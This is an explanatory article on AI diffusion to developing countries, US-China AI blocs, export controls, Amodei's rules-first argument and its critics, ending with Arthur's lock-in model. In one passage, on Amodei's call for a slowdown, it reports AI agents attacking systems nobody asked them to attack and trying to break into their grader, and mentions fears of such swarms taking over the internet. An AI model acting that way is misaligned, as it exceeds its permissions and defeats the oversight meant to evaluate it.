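# Spreading advanced AI to developing countries and the risk of rival AI blocs

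## The dispute and its terms

Governments, companies and researchers disagree about how fast advanced artificial intelligence should spread to developing countries, and on whose terms. Supporters of rapid spread argue that AI could bring poorer countries better medicine, better teaching and faster growth. Others urge caution because the world has not yet settled its rules for AI, the United States and China lead in building it, and a split into rival camps could leave one camp under authoritarian rule that is very hard to dislodge. Some people who fear that outcome want democracies to secure a lead before the most powerful systems reach rival states.

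Governments in poorer countries tend to face the choice in the form of a contract. In May 2024, during President William Ruto's state visit to Washington, Microsoft and G42, an AI and cloud company from Abu Dhabi, announced a $1 billion package for Kenya. According to G42, the main project was a data centre at Olkaria that would run on geothermal power and host a regional branch of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The companies also promised an open-source language model in Swahili and English, fibre cables, and digital training for all government employees. Kenya would adopt a "cloud-first" policy, encouraging ministries and state firms to move their data and computing to the cloud. The American and Emirati governments helped draft the letter of intent.

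By September 2025 the developers had not broken ground. Ruto later said the centre would need a third of Kenya's installed capacity of about 3,000 megawatts, and that "we would need to shut off power for half the country" (Semafor, *Energy shortfall ‘problem’ scuppers Kenya’s $1B Microsoft data center*, 2026). Half is more than the third he cited, and he was arguing for a $38 billion infrastructure plan at the time, but the centre would still have been far larger than the 44-megawatt site under construction at Tatu City, near Nairobi, which counts as East Africa's largest. Money was the other obstacle. The National Treasury withheld its approval, and Quartz (2026), drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, says the two companies demanded that Kenya guarantee to buy a fixed amount of computing capacity each year, which was more than the government would accept. A senior Kenyan official said talks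 were continuing. In September 2026, Whitehead still called it Microsoft's most stalled African project in *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead* (2026).

Kenya had alternatives to this data centre. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, had already built one at Konza, south-east of Nairobi, and finished its first phase in July 2020. According to AidData's *China Eximbank provides RMB 1.225 billion government concessional loan*, a Chinese state bank lent about $185 million in 2023 dollars for the project, at 2% interest over 19.5 years, with no repayment for the first seven. An analysis from Georgetown University attributes much of Huawei's appeal in Africa to this sort of finance, because the company combines buildings, services and Chinese state credit in one offer. Telecompaper's *Oracle discusses Nairobi Region progress with Kenyan government* reported in November 2026 that Oracle,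 another American firm, was moving towards opening a Nairobi cloud region inside a data centre run by iXAfrica. Kenya is one of the countries in between, meaning countries that both the United States and China court and that have committed to neither.

### What there is to share

In this debate, diffusion means the spread of AI to new users, firms and countries, including the ability to run it and build on it. That ability matters because a country can have millions of people using a chatbot but no means of its own to keep it running.

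Advanced AI is a stack of layers, each of which depends on the one below. Chips are at the bottom. Data centres house the chips, and cloud services rent out their capacity. Chips and data-centre capacity together are called compute. Models run on compute, and applications, such as a tutoring program or a tool that reads X-rays, are built on the models. The official American list, in the White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (Executive Order 14320, 2025), also includes networking, data pipelines and security measures. The order invites groups of American firms to offer the whole stack abroad as a single package, much as Microsoft and G42 had done in Kenya a year earlier.

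Few countries hold the lower layers. Yadav (2026) writes in *Global AI* that research, compute and investment are concentrating in a handful of places, while the largest and fastest-growing groups of users are appearing in India, Indonesia, Brazil, Nigeria and nearby markets. Africa hosts 0.6% of the world's data-centre capacity, according to Africa Confidential's *Data centre boom hits power shortages* (2026).

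A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability of its time. A developer that wants to keep control of such a model runs it on servers it manages and sells access over the internet. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its parameters, the numbers set during training, so that anyone with enough hardware can run and alter it. A frontier model can also be open-weight.

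To "share AI" can therefore mean several quite different things.

| What crosses the border | What the recipient can do with it | What the supplier can take back |
|---|---|---|
| A finished product of AI, such as a medicine | Treat patients, but not develop the next medicine | Future deliveries |
| Access to a model over the internet | Use the model on the supplier's terms | All further access, at once |
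| An open-weight model | Run it, study it, retrain it, remove its safeguards | Nothing, though the supplier can stop publishing newer ones |
| Cloud services from a data centre on the recipient's soil | Use nearby compute on the operator's terms | The service, while the building and machines stay |
| Chips and a data centre that the recipient owns and runs | Run any model it can get, and train its own | Spare parts, software updates and the next generation of chips |

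Large-scale withdrawal of access to AI models over the internet has already happened. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, received a letter from the US Commerce Department. The letter ordered it to suspend access to its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for "any foreign national", including its own foreign staff (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Anthropic announced the same day that it had cut access (Martin, *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban*, 2026). A foreign hospital or ministry that had built a service on either model would have had a few hours' notice at most. The order lasted 18 days, according to *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (Chicago Policy Review, 2026).

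The legal tool was export controls, government limits on selling specified goods abroad. The US government had aimed them mainly at advanced chips and the machines that make them. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) calls the June order the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models.

A developer with access to a stronger AI model can train its own model on the stronger one's outputs, a technique called distillation. Cutting off access later does not remove the abilities copied this way.

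Cloud services can stop just as suddenly, sometimes because of rules from a government other than the supplier's own. After the European Union imposed new sanctions over Russia, the American company Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner with Russian ties, and restored them days later, Lawfare reported. Nayara went to the Delhi High Court. Microsoft later promised its Indian public-sector customers clearer notice if a foreign government forces it to suspend service, and legal action to preserve their access where appropriate, according to Outlook Business. Those promises give customers more time to respond, but Microsoft can still suspend their services.

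Control of a data centre depends on who holds which part. KenGen, Kenya's electricity generating company, owns the land at Olkaria. Global Voices' *From blooms to bytes* (2026) describes G42 as the lead on infrastructure and Microsoft, which has invested $1.5 billion in G42, as the supplier of the software and cloud platform. In an extreme case, Kenya could have seized the building, but the servers would have been of little use until someone replaced the software and the people who ran it. At Konza, the Kenyan state is the borrower, and the Chinese hold over the project works more slowly, through a loan with repayments until 2038. AidData notes that the loan has already been part of a debt restructuring.

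### Four positions

An AI bloc is a group of countries, led by one power, that share a supply of AI technology and a set of rules for it. Two existing groups could become blocs. Pax Silica, the US-led coalition on AI supply chains, dates from December 2025, and the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a Chinese initiative, dates from July 2026. Countries that get their hardware from a power can also adopt its rules. According to Georgetown University's analysis, Senegal was the first African country to copy China's requirement that all servers stay within the national borders. A Chinese state loan paid for Senegal's national data centre. This is weak evidence of a bloc, though, because a government might also want such a rule so that it can watch its citizens or keep its records out of reach of foreign courts.

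Entrenchment means that a government, bloc or technology has become very hard to displace. A technology can become entrenched without anyone planning it. If the Olkaria deal had gone through, Kenyan ministries would have moved their records onto Azure and Microsoft would have trained civil servants, making it more expensive each year to change supplier. Entrenchment of a government is the more serious worry, because AI could let rulers watch and control a population so thoroughly that no opposition gets started.

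The rules-first argument is that democracies should secure a lead in AI, and with it the stronger bargaining position on global rules, before the most powerful AI spreads to rival states. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends this argument in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, where he worries about a world "carved up into two pieces", one of them authoritarian.

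A second school wants its own country to export AI quickly, so that a rival's AI does not take hold. One aim of Executive Order 14320 is to decrease "international dependence on AI technologies developed by our adversaries". An official in Beijing could make the same argument about American AI.

Others would share AI widely and make the rules in bodies open to all states. Dwarkesh Patel put part of this case to Amodei in an interview, saying that the West chose to engage with an authoritarian China from the 1970s and that more than a billion people became much better off. People such as Aditya Vashistha, a computing researcher at Cornell University, object to who makes the rules. According to the summary of *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* (Vashistha, 2026), most of the world has little say in how the technology is built, tested and governed.

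The remaining position rejects the race for a lead altogether. Its supporters think the race itself is the danger, because each side will cut corners on safety to stay in front and will treat third countries as territory to win. They would rather agree on limits with the rival than try to get ahead of it, and they doubt that any winner, democratic or not, would use the lead well.

### Where the positions conflict

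These camps disagree less about a data centre in Kenya than their slogans suggest. Amodei would deny chips and data centres to China, yet he told Patel that it would be "great to build data centers in Africa", as long as China does not own them. Promoters of American exports also want the data centre built, and their executive order requires every export package to obey US export controls, so their policy of selling quickly already restricts some sales. Advocates of wide sharing would welcome the compute and ask who controls it. Even an opponent of the race could accept a data centre that runs software for clinics and schools, but would want to know who was renting it, because a site drawing some 1,000 megawatts could also train large models.

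Much of the dispute comes from confusing two questions: what to withhold from a rival that builds frontier AI, and what to share with everyone else. Kenya has no frontier developer, so an argument for keeping chips from China doesn't settle what should happen at Olkaria, in Kenya. The questions are fairly easy to separate for physical goods, because a seller can ship chips to Nairobi and refuse to ship them to Shanghai. Amodei would sell medical cures to authoritarian countries as well.

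For open-weight models, the questions cannot be separated, because a developer cannot make a model available to Kenya without also making it available to China. Anyone who wants poor countries to have a frontier model that no foreign government can switch off has to accept that China will have it too. Advocates of wide sharing and advocates of the rules-first argument disagree on this point, and careful drafting will not resolve their disagreement.

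The June order merged the questions in the opposite direction, by cutting off every foreigner to address a national-security concern. It also put the goal of withholding AI in conflict with the goal of exporting it. Brookings published a commentary arguing that the cut-off damaged American hopes of selling AI abroad, because distrust of American technology was already a leading reason for governments to build their own. The commentary counts about 46 countries putting public money into about 135 such "sovereign AI" projects. This movement was already under way, so the figure cannot show how much the June order added to it. Chicago Policy Review expects Washington to try a more targeted approach next, giving different countries different versions of the same model.

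The underlying conflict is over the power to withdraw a service. Exporters see this power as a safeguard against misuse and a source of influence, but it gives countries that depend on the service a reason to hesitate. The stated American aim of "continued technological dominance" does little to reassure them. The dispute over rules is narrower than it appears. Amodei expects a negotiation and does not want one country to dictate its result, but he disagrees with the advocates of open bodies about whether democracies should build up an advantage before negotiating.

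Several kinds of evidence bear on the choice, but each addresses only part of it. A formal model of a race can show which assumptions produce a dangerous result, but not whether real governments fit them. Field trials measure whether an AI tutor or a diagnostic tool helps people in a given place, which indicates something about what people lose by waiting but doesn't address the risk of blocs. Adoption data show who uses AI now, while projections of growth depend heavily on assumptions about electricity, skills and prices. Studies of exported surveillance technology come closest to testing the fear of entrenchment, but governments that buy such tools already differ from those that do not, so cause and effect are hard to separate. States have shared a few earlier technologies, before or after agreeing on rules, but there are too few cases for statistics and none is quite like AI. The policy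 record since 2025 shows what governments deliver as well as what they announce, and Olkaria shows how far the two can differ. The contracts, votes and opinion polls of the countries in between show what those countries want, which nobody can infer from the other evidence.

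## The argument for letting democracies set the rules first

Dario Amodei has argued for letting democracies set the rules first in essays and interviews since 2024, revising his argument over time. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* set out an early version, which he called an "entente strategy" after a forthcoming paper by RAND, an American policy institute. A coalition of democracies would secure the supply chain for AI, build quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. Even a temporary lead would give the coalition military superiority to use as a stick. As a carrot, it would offer the benefits of AI to more and more countries in return for their support in promoting democracy. Amodei compared this offer to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology. The last adversaries, by then isolated,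 would do better to stop competing and accept the same offer. He called the best outcome an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union broke up.

Amodei's argument is about what he calls "powerful AI". In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he described it as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thought it might be one or two years away, or considerably further.

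Amodei wants democracies to have more leverage than their rivals when the powers eventually negotiate rules. One reason is that two states with equally powerful AI might not be able to deter each other reliably. Another is that AI would let a government repress its people without willing human enforcers, so even a peaceful division of the world could leave half of it under a regime that nobody can remove. A third is that a small early lead may grow into a large one, because AI helps to build better AI.

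### What he would share and what he would withhold

In a February 2026 interview, Amodei told Patel that cures could go to authoritarian countries but chips, data centres and the AI industry itself could not. He gives more detail in his essays.

| | China | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines that AI helps to discover | Sell them | Sell them, and use philanthropy where markets do not deliver |
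| Chips and chip-making tools | Withhold them | Share them freely with members of a trusted coalition |
| Data centres | Withhold them | Build them unless China would own them, with caution about very large ones where the rule of law is weak |
| Companies that build on AI | Do not help an AI industry to grow | Help local drug and biotech firms to start |

Amodei worries more about poor countries missing out than about rich ones, because markets in poor countries often fail to deliver even the medicines that already exist. In 2024 he guessed that perhaps half of the health benefits from AI could reach the poorest countries within five to ten years of powerful AI. He was less confident about economic growth, and called 20% annual growth in the developing world a dream scenario. Patel objected that poor countries have usually caught up by combining under-used labour with foreign capital and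 know-how, and that this route closes if labour stops being scarce. Amodei replied that growth should come from inside these countries, through data centres and AI-driven drug companies with local people supervising the models. This is more a hope than a plan, and Kenya's trouble finding power for a single data centre suggests that a lot would have to come first.

The Olkaria project also shows how Amodei's tests can conflict. It passes the test he gave Patel, because China would not have owned the site. But in a footnote to the January essay, he urges caution about very large data centres where legal safeguards are weak, since a government could seize one and use the AI inside it. He ranks this danger well below the one from China, because owning a data centre does not enable a country to develop frontier models. He also sees a case for such sites when companies from democracies control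 them. Olkaria's centre would have been very large, drawing about 1,000 megawatts, and the firm leading on the infrastructure came from Abu Dhabi, which is not a democracy.

By June 2026, Amodei had developed his earlier idea of offering incentives into something closer to a membership scheme. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a coalition whose members would share chips and chip-making equipment freely and deny them to adversaries. Members would coordinate safety rules and approve each other's medicines faster, which could bring new drugs to poor countries sooner. They would have to reject AI-powered repression but would keep full authority over their own affairs. The coalition would make joining steadily more attractive and staying out steadily less attractive.

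This coalition would itself be an AI bloc, so the strategy would at first create the kind of division it is meant to prevent. Amodei answers that the coalition would keep expanding, ideally until every country had joined. In the meantime, a non-aligned country that wanted both a Chinese loan and an American cloud service would come under pressure to choose between them.

In the January essay, Amodei also considered a more radical position, that autocracy is "simply not a form of government that people can accept" once powerful AI exists. Patel took this to imply that the Chinese Communist Party could not continue to exist. Amodei answered that he had not necessarily endorsed the view, that it might prove right or too extreme, and that committing to overthrow every authoritarian government would provoke dangerous reactions now. He does endorse the weaker claim that authoritarian rule would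 become a graver matter in an age of powerful AI than it is today. But his recommendations come closer to the radical position than this answer suggests. In the same essay, he proposes that democracies use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", which an official in Beijing could reasonably read as a threat to the regime.

### Anthropic's two scenarios

On 14 May 2026 Amodei's company turned the argument into a policy programme. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes a contest on four fronts:

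- intelligence, or who develops the most capable models;
- domestic adoption, or who puts AI to use fastest in the economy and the state;
- global distribution, or whose AI stack the world economy runs on;
- resilience, or who stays politically stable through the economic upheaval.

Anthropic considers model intelligence the most important area of competition, but concedes that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster at home and selling them cheaply abroad.

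In the first of its two scenarios for 2028, the United States has tightened export controls and curbed distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the lead is growing. China does not match the newest American models until 2029 or 2030, and Chinese firms find customers in only a small group of autocracies. Democracies use their lead to set rules and norms. In the second scenario, the United States has done neither. Chinese models trail by a few months, and Huawei and Alibaba data centres are common around the world, especially in poorer markets. These data centres use older chips and host models that are second-best but cheap, which gives Beijing influence over the countries that use them.

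The lead of 12 to 24 months is a conditional forecast. In May, Anthropic estimated that American models were at least several months ahead and said it "may be possible" to lock in the longer lead. Its argument is based on computing power, and it cites an analysis projecting that Huawei would produce 4% as much in total as the American chipmaker Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories have kept up through smuggled chips, rented data centres abroad and distillation, so the shortage would hold them back if those routes were closed. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called chips and the tools for making them the most significant factor that Washington can control. There is dispute over how much of the existing lead the controls explain.

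Anthropic also wants the US government to promote American AI abroad, because "locking in trusted American infrastructure now" would deny Chinese suppliers a foothold. In January, Amodei likened the idea of spreading an American stack around the world to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing had made the casings. The two positions are compatible, since he was attacking sales to China and the company's paper concerns sales to everyone else. The paper treats these other customers mainly as markets to keep from China. But "locking in" matters to the customers too, because a ministry that cannot afford to change supplier has lost most of its bargaining power, even if it trusts the supplier.

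Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, replied in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that two scenarios are too few. He doubts that China would adopt AI faster than the United States, because Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate. He also thinks the idea of two separate national stacks is fanciful. Perplexity, an American start-up, lets subscribers use the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, and earlier offered a version of DeepSeek-R1, another Chinese model, that it had retrained to remove the censorship. Anthropic presents its scenarios as hypothetical illustrations of what policy could do, so they don't have to cover every outcome. But it bases policy recommendations on comparing them, and the comparison leaves out some realistic possibilities. China could stay close behind while firms in democracies adapt its models for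 their own use, or the two governments could agree on limits before either has a commanding lead.

### Two equal powers

Patel asked Amodei why the United States and China should not both have powerful AI. Amodei gave two reasons. The first is that if attack turns out to be easier than defence, either side could destroy the other, as with nuclear weapons but more dangerously. The second is that the outcome of a war would be harder to predict. Nuclear deterrence is stable because both sides know roughly how a war would end, but with AI each might believe it had a 90% chance of winning, which would make a fight much more likely. In an earlier conversation with Jordan Schneider, host of the ChinaTalk podcast, Amodei gave another reason to fear parity. Two evenly matched powers would have almost nothing to stop them pushing the technology forward, because its economic and military value makes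 it rational for both to continue.

Patel objected that this is a general argument against letting AI spread at all. Amodei said only that AI would spread eventually, and moved on to the danger of repression. The objection succeeds against this premise taken alone, because uncertainty about who would win could just as well unsettle relations between the United States and a well-armed India. Amodei needs his claims about authoritarian government to explain why China in particular should trail.

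A large lead also creates instability. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot just stop while China continues, but asks how China would react to the overwhelming American advantage that Amodei wants. A government that expects to fall hopelessly behind has a motive to act before that happens. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a Current Affairs essay, makes the same point using the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive measures look like aggression to another and set off an arms race. Amodei told Patel that he does not want the leading side to declare itself in charge, and that "the other side is always catching up". He seems to want a lead big enough to bargain with but not so big that it looks like preparation for conquest. It is hard to see how a country could aim for a lead of that size, or how its rival could tell that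 it meant to stop there.

### How quickly a lead would matter

Bauschard also asks how a lead in AI models would become military domination, which also depends on factories, energy, minerals, logistics and alliances. In his June essay, Amodei imagines a data centre holding 100 million geniuses, with 10 million each assigned to strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research and so on. A country three years behind could then resemble medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. The comparison illustrates how large an advantage he expects but offers no evidence for it, and somebody outside the data centre would still have to build the drones.

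Ding's evidence comes from general-purpose technologies, which have uses across the whole economy. In his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he examined more than ten of them and found that they spread slowly. His research on electricity found that it changed armed forces over decades, mostly through communications, transport and logistics and less through spectacular new weapons. Anthropic says that a regime could field a new AI capability in weeks. According to Ding, the company's source for this is a discussion of the war in Ukraine, where development cycles have become that short, and he thinks people have overhyped AI's role in drones there. He adds an example from OpenAI, where three engineers tried to build a software product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up poor AI output, and they had to reorganise their work around supervising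 AI agents, a change that would be far larger for an army.

Amodei accepts part of this. He told Patel that AI would spread faster than any earlier technology "but not infinitely fast", and pointed to Anthropic's revenue, which reached about $100 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024 and $9 billion to $10 billion in 2025. Revenue measures how fast customers buy a tool, not how fast they reorganise to make full use of it. Cyberattacks are a better example for his side, because a state whose model can find and combine software flaws needs no new factories to launch them. Anthropic reports that Firefox's makers, using its Claude Mythos Preview model, fixed more security bugs in the browser in one month than in all of 2025. Ding answers that the same exercise showed many of Firefox's defences to be fairly solid, and that AI may not help attackers more than defenders.

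One reader who had learned a lot from Ding's book commented under his essay that Ding had barely considered recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. That criticism has held up well. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing role in building its successors. Ding's joke that transformative AI is always two years away looks weaker than it did in May. His evidence about armies and factories still stands, since a model can improve quickly without the people around it doing so.

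The case for the policy depends heavily on which timetable is right. Ding argues that if AI takes a decade or more to change national power, the drawbacks of export controls matter more, above all that they push China to make its own advanced chips. Amodei would still refuse to sell China chips in that case, because he thinks China will build its own chip industry whatever the United States does. But he also writes that denying chips can slow China by a few years at most. Those years are the ones that matter on his timetable, though on Ding's the controls would stop holding China back before the advantage did much good.

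### Repression without enforcers

An autocrat today depends on soldiers to fire, police to make arrests and officials to keep files, and some of them will refuse. Amodei's January essay argues that AI would remove this limit. A drone army could follow every citizen. A surveillance system could read all electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who never said so openly. An AI companion could spend years shaping someone's opinions. Anyone resisting would face these tools without powerful AI of their own, so Amodei does not trust a balance of power to solve the problem. Several well-matched powers might each repress their own people indefinitely, as the rival empires do in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, even if they never fought one another.

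Anthropic's main example is Xinjiang, in western China, where state security agencies use facial recognition, biometric records and communications monitoring against ethnic minorities. The agencies still have human staff, so Xinjiang is evidence that AI multiplies what enforcers can do, while the claim that AI will replace them is a forecast. Even partial replacement would be worrying, because a ruler who depends on a few thousand loyal technicians has fewer people to fear than one who depends on a million soldiers.

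Patel accepted the danger but doubted the remedy, because a regime may not need much AI to stay in power. He imagined a North Korea whose AI is far worse than everyone else's but good enough to control its people. Chinese laboratories already have models not far behind the American ones, so if he is right, keeping the best chips from China will do little for people inside the country. Amodei suggested that perhaps everyone in an authoritarian country could have an AI model that protects them from surveillance, and that the government might not be able to suppress it and still stay in power. He recalled that people had once hoped for something similar from social media and the internet, and had been wrong. "I don't know if it would work, but it's worth a try," he said. That leaves chip controls with the narrower purpose of limiting the power China can use beyond its borders.

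Ding disputes the claim that a strong Chinese AI industry would entrench repression around the world. He quotes two scholars of internet governance, Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, who doubt that Chinese internet infrastructure makes governments more repressive unless they have already embraced authoritarianism. In their view, people who fear this are repeating, in reverse, the mistake of those who expected the internet to bring democracy. Amodei is less of a determinist than this criticism suggests. In 2024 he wrote that he saw no strong reason to think AI would inherently favour democracy or peace, and that people would have to fight for that result. But he thinks surveillance and propaganda favour autocrats, and that AI-enabled totalitarianism may be the default outcome in China and in other autocracies that import its surveillance technology. Testing that claim requires studies of what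 governments did after they bought such systems, since general reasoning about the technology can't settle it.

### A lead that feeds on itself

Amodei fears that whoever leads when AI begins to design its successors may get even further ahead. Anthropic adds that an advantage in chips can compound, because a lab with more chips can run more experiments and find better algorithms, which let it do more with the same chips.

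According to Anthropic, Chinese laboratories were only months behind the leaders in May 2026, even though the United States and its allies had a large advantage in compute. The company blames smuggling, foreign data centres and distillation. If it is right about distillation, a developer loses some of its lead whenever it sells access to a model, because a rival can pose as an ordinary customer and train on the model's outputs. Protecting the lead would then mean checking customers much more closely everywhere, which would burden start-ups in cities such as Lagos and Dhaka even though the policy was aimed at China.

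Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the entente strategy is fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security, whatever one's ethics or geopolitical preferences. He says nobody knows how to control AI smarter than people, so a race for superiority ends with AI that no government controls, and a democracy that won the race would gain nothing. In a later post, he described a camp within AI safety that regards superintelligence as inevitable and therefore wants its own side to build it first.

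Amodei replied in January that if chip controls slowed the autocracies by a few years, democracies could use that lead to build more carefully and still win comfortably. He called stopping the technology, or even substantially slowing it, "fundamentally untenable". By September he was calling for a slowdown. Recursive self-improvement had changed his mind, as had an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the program that was grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside every frontier company, that companies in democracies coordinate their pace, and that democratic governments then seek agreement with authoritarian ones, if they can verify compliance.

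This was a large concession to Tegmark. A frontier American laboratory had lost control of its own agents, with no Chinese rival involved. Amodei still differs from Tegmark in two ways. He believes that careful developers can make powerful AI safe in the time available, though he wrote in November that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He also wants any slowdown to preserve the American lead. Ding doubts that a large lead produces safer outcomes, and formal models of AI races partly support him, because their results depend on what each team knows about the others.

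The new position also changes the premise that a lead in AI reinforces itself. In May, Anthropic counted on AI research by AI to turn its compute advantage into a durable lead. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called for legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. If democracies hold back the process that would widen their lead, the lead has to come mainly from slowing China down. That makes chip controls even more important to his plan than they were in 2024.

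### Leverage at the negotiating table

Amodei expects a moment, or a short series of moments, when AI gives one side a decisive advantage in national security. AI might make nuclear deterrence unreliable, for example, or let one government see into every computer system. He told Patel that "the initial conditions matter" because the powers will then negotiate a new order, openly or tacitly, and he wants liberal democracy to have the stronger bargaining position.

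Patel was unsure that such a moment would come. He had interviewed Amodei three years earlier, assuming a turning point was near, but AI had instead kept improving and spreading. If that continues, people everywhere, including in authoritarian countries, will get more AI each year, and nobody can say in advance who will gain most. Amodei conceded that he does not know what the critical moment would be, or whether there is only one. A weaker form of his premise still holds, because governments bargain over technology all the time and a stronger position usually helps.

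It is harder to say whether China would accept rules made this way. Anthropic argues that safety talks go best when the United States has a large advantage. Ding replies that tighter chip controls will damage cooperation, and notes that a future agreement might rely on verification features in the chips themselves. That would be hard to arrange with a country that cannot buy them. Beijing's reaction to the September essay supports his concern. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the essay called on Washington to crack down on chip smuggling and on China's remote use of foreign data centres, and also appealed for a slower pace. China's commerce ministry responded to the restrictions. Even so, Washington and Beijing have agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in November while insisting that export controls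 stay. Some cooperation is evidently possible during a contest over chips, though a hotline constrains either government far less than a limit on what it may build.

Patel also argued that engagement with China had brought benefits before, and that denying it chips gives up gains from trade on both sides. Amodei answered that in a world of powerful AI, growth will come easily, but fair distribution and political freedom will be hard to secure. Much of his case for delay depends on this belief. If growth comes easily, a better political settlement is well worth a few years of lost trade. But the lost trade does more harm if growth comes slowly and depends on electricity, schools and roads, and poor countries are least able to bear that harm.

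### Who profits and who could abuse the lead

Anthropic sells frontier models that compete with cheap Chinese ones. Restrictions on Chinese chips and distillation would hold back its rivals, and government support for American exports would help it find customers. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei was calling for a slower race while his company was winning it. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had claimed a potential market of $30 trillion. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), from the Chinese state outlet Global Times, makes the charge more bluntly. In it, Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, calls Amodei's position contradictory because he admits that a global slowdown needs China's cooperation but still asks for measures against it. David Sacks, who advised President Trump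 on AI, made a related point from the opposite political direction. According to *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026), from the Chinese news site 观察者网, he said companies that believed their models were dangerous could slow down by themselves, since giving up some performance for reliability was good business anyway.

Amodei fairly answers part of this by pointing out that the other side has financial interests too, which he blames for Washington's willingness to sell chips to China. Anthropic's interest in the conclusion doesn't make it false, but it is a good reason to look for independent evidence on the company's factual claims, such as how much distillation has helped Chinese laboratories. Ding warns that such scrutiny may be getting scarcer because many of the people best able to criticise the paper now work for Anthropic or hope to.

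Amodei himself warns that the winners could abuse their power. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the actor he fears most, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. He writes that because AI tools need so few operators, a democratic government could get around the safeguards that normally stop it from turning its army or spies on its own citizens, and that some democracies are already letting those safeguards erode. He compares a well-armed democracy to an immune system, which protects the body but can also attack it. He also warns that an AI company could use its products to manipulate millions of users.

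He would rule out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda. In June he proposed that the United States ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, stop the government from buying bulk personal data for surveillance, and give anyone facing government action the right to use AI as capable as the government's. He also wants outside checks on companies, and cites Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the firm to its mission, as a first step.

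An essay in Current Affairs finds all this inadequate. It calls Amodei's division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies shockingly simplistic, and accuses him of handing a terrible power to the American military under a president who had just invaded another country. Even if one rejects that description of the United States, timing is a problem, because Anthropic already supplies AI to American defence and intelligence agencies, while Congress has yet to pass most of the safeguards Amodei lists. Foreigners would have even less protection, because his safeguards mostly concern what a government does to its own people. Washington's June 2026 cut-off of Anthropic's two strongest models applied to citizens of allied democracies too, so any government invited to join his coalition would want to know what would stop Washington from doing that again.

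## Formal models of races, entrenchment and delay

Economics has a precise counterpart to Amodei's remark that initial conditions matter. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) describes two technologies that both improve as more people adopt them. The market can end up with only one of them, possibly the worse one. Arthur calls this entrenchment "lock-in." Scott Page, in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, credits Arthur with showing that markets choose the best technology only under certain conditions. Economists had tended to assume that markets would choose it.

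### How an early lead captures later adopters

*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur 1983), an earlier version of the paper, starts with an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. At first they split more or less at random. Once one side gets far enough ahead, everyone else joins it. Nobody can predict which side will win, and an event as small as a dog running into the road might decide it.

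In the full model, buyers arrive in random order. Each must immediately choose one of two technologies, picks the one worth more to it at that moment, and keeps it. Half of the buyers naturally prefer one technology and half prefer the other, but each earlier adopter of a technology adds a fixed amount to its value.

Suppose the buyers are countries choosing between an American and a Chinese AI stack. One country values the American stack 10 units above the Chinese one, and each earlier adopter adds 0.5 units to the value of the stack it chose. The country will choose the Chinese stack once that stack is more than 20 adopters ahead, because the lead is then worth more than 20 × 0.5 = 10 units. With 30 adopters on the American side and 51 on the Chinese side, the American stack is worth 10 + 15 = 25 units to this country and the Chinese stack 25.5, so the country chooses the Chinese one. Every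 later country with the same preferences does the same, and the lead keeps growing. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online guide to the mathematics, describes the threshold as a point of no return.

Below the threshold, the lead moves up and down like a gambler's winnings in a coin-tossing game. If the queue never ends, one side is certain to cross the threshold eventually. With these numbers, a stack that is already 10 adopters ahead wins about three times in four.

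In reality the queue is finite. The United Nations has 193 members, but in this example it takes more than 400 choices on average before every later country chooses the same stack. If 193 countries chose in random order, with half preferring each stack, one stack would cross the threshold in only a little over a quarter of cases. Doubling the pull to one unit per adopter halves the threshold to 10, and one stack then crosses it in more than 80% of cases. The numbers are invented, but the outcome would be just as sensitive to the strength of the pull with real ones.

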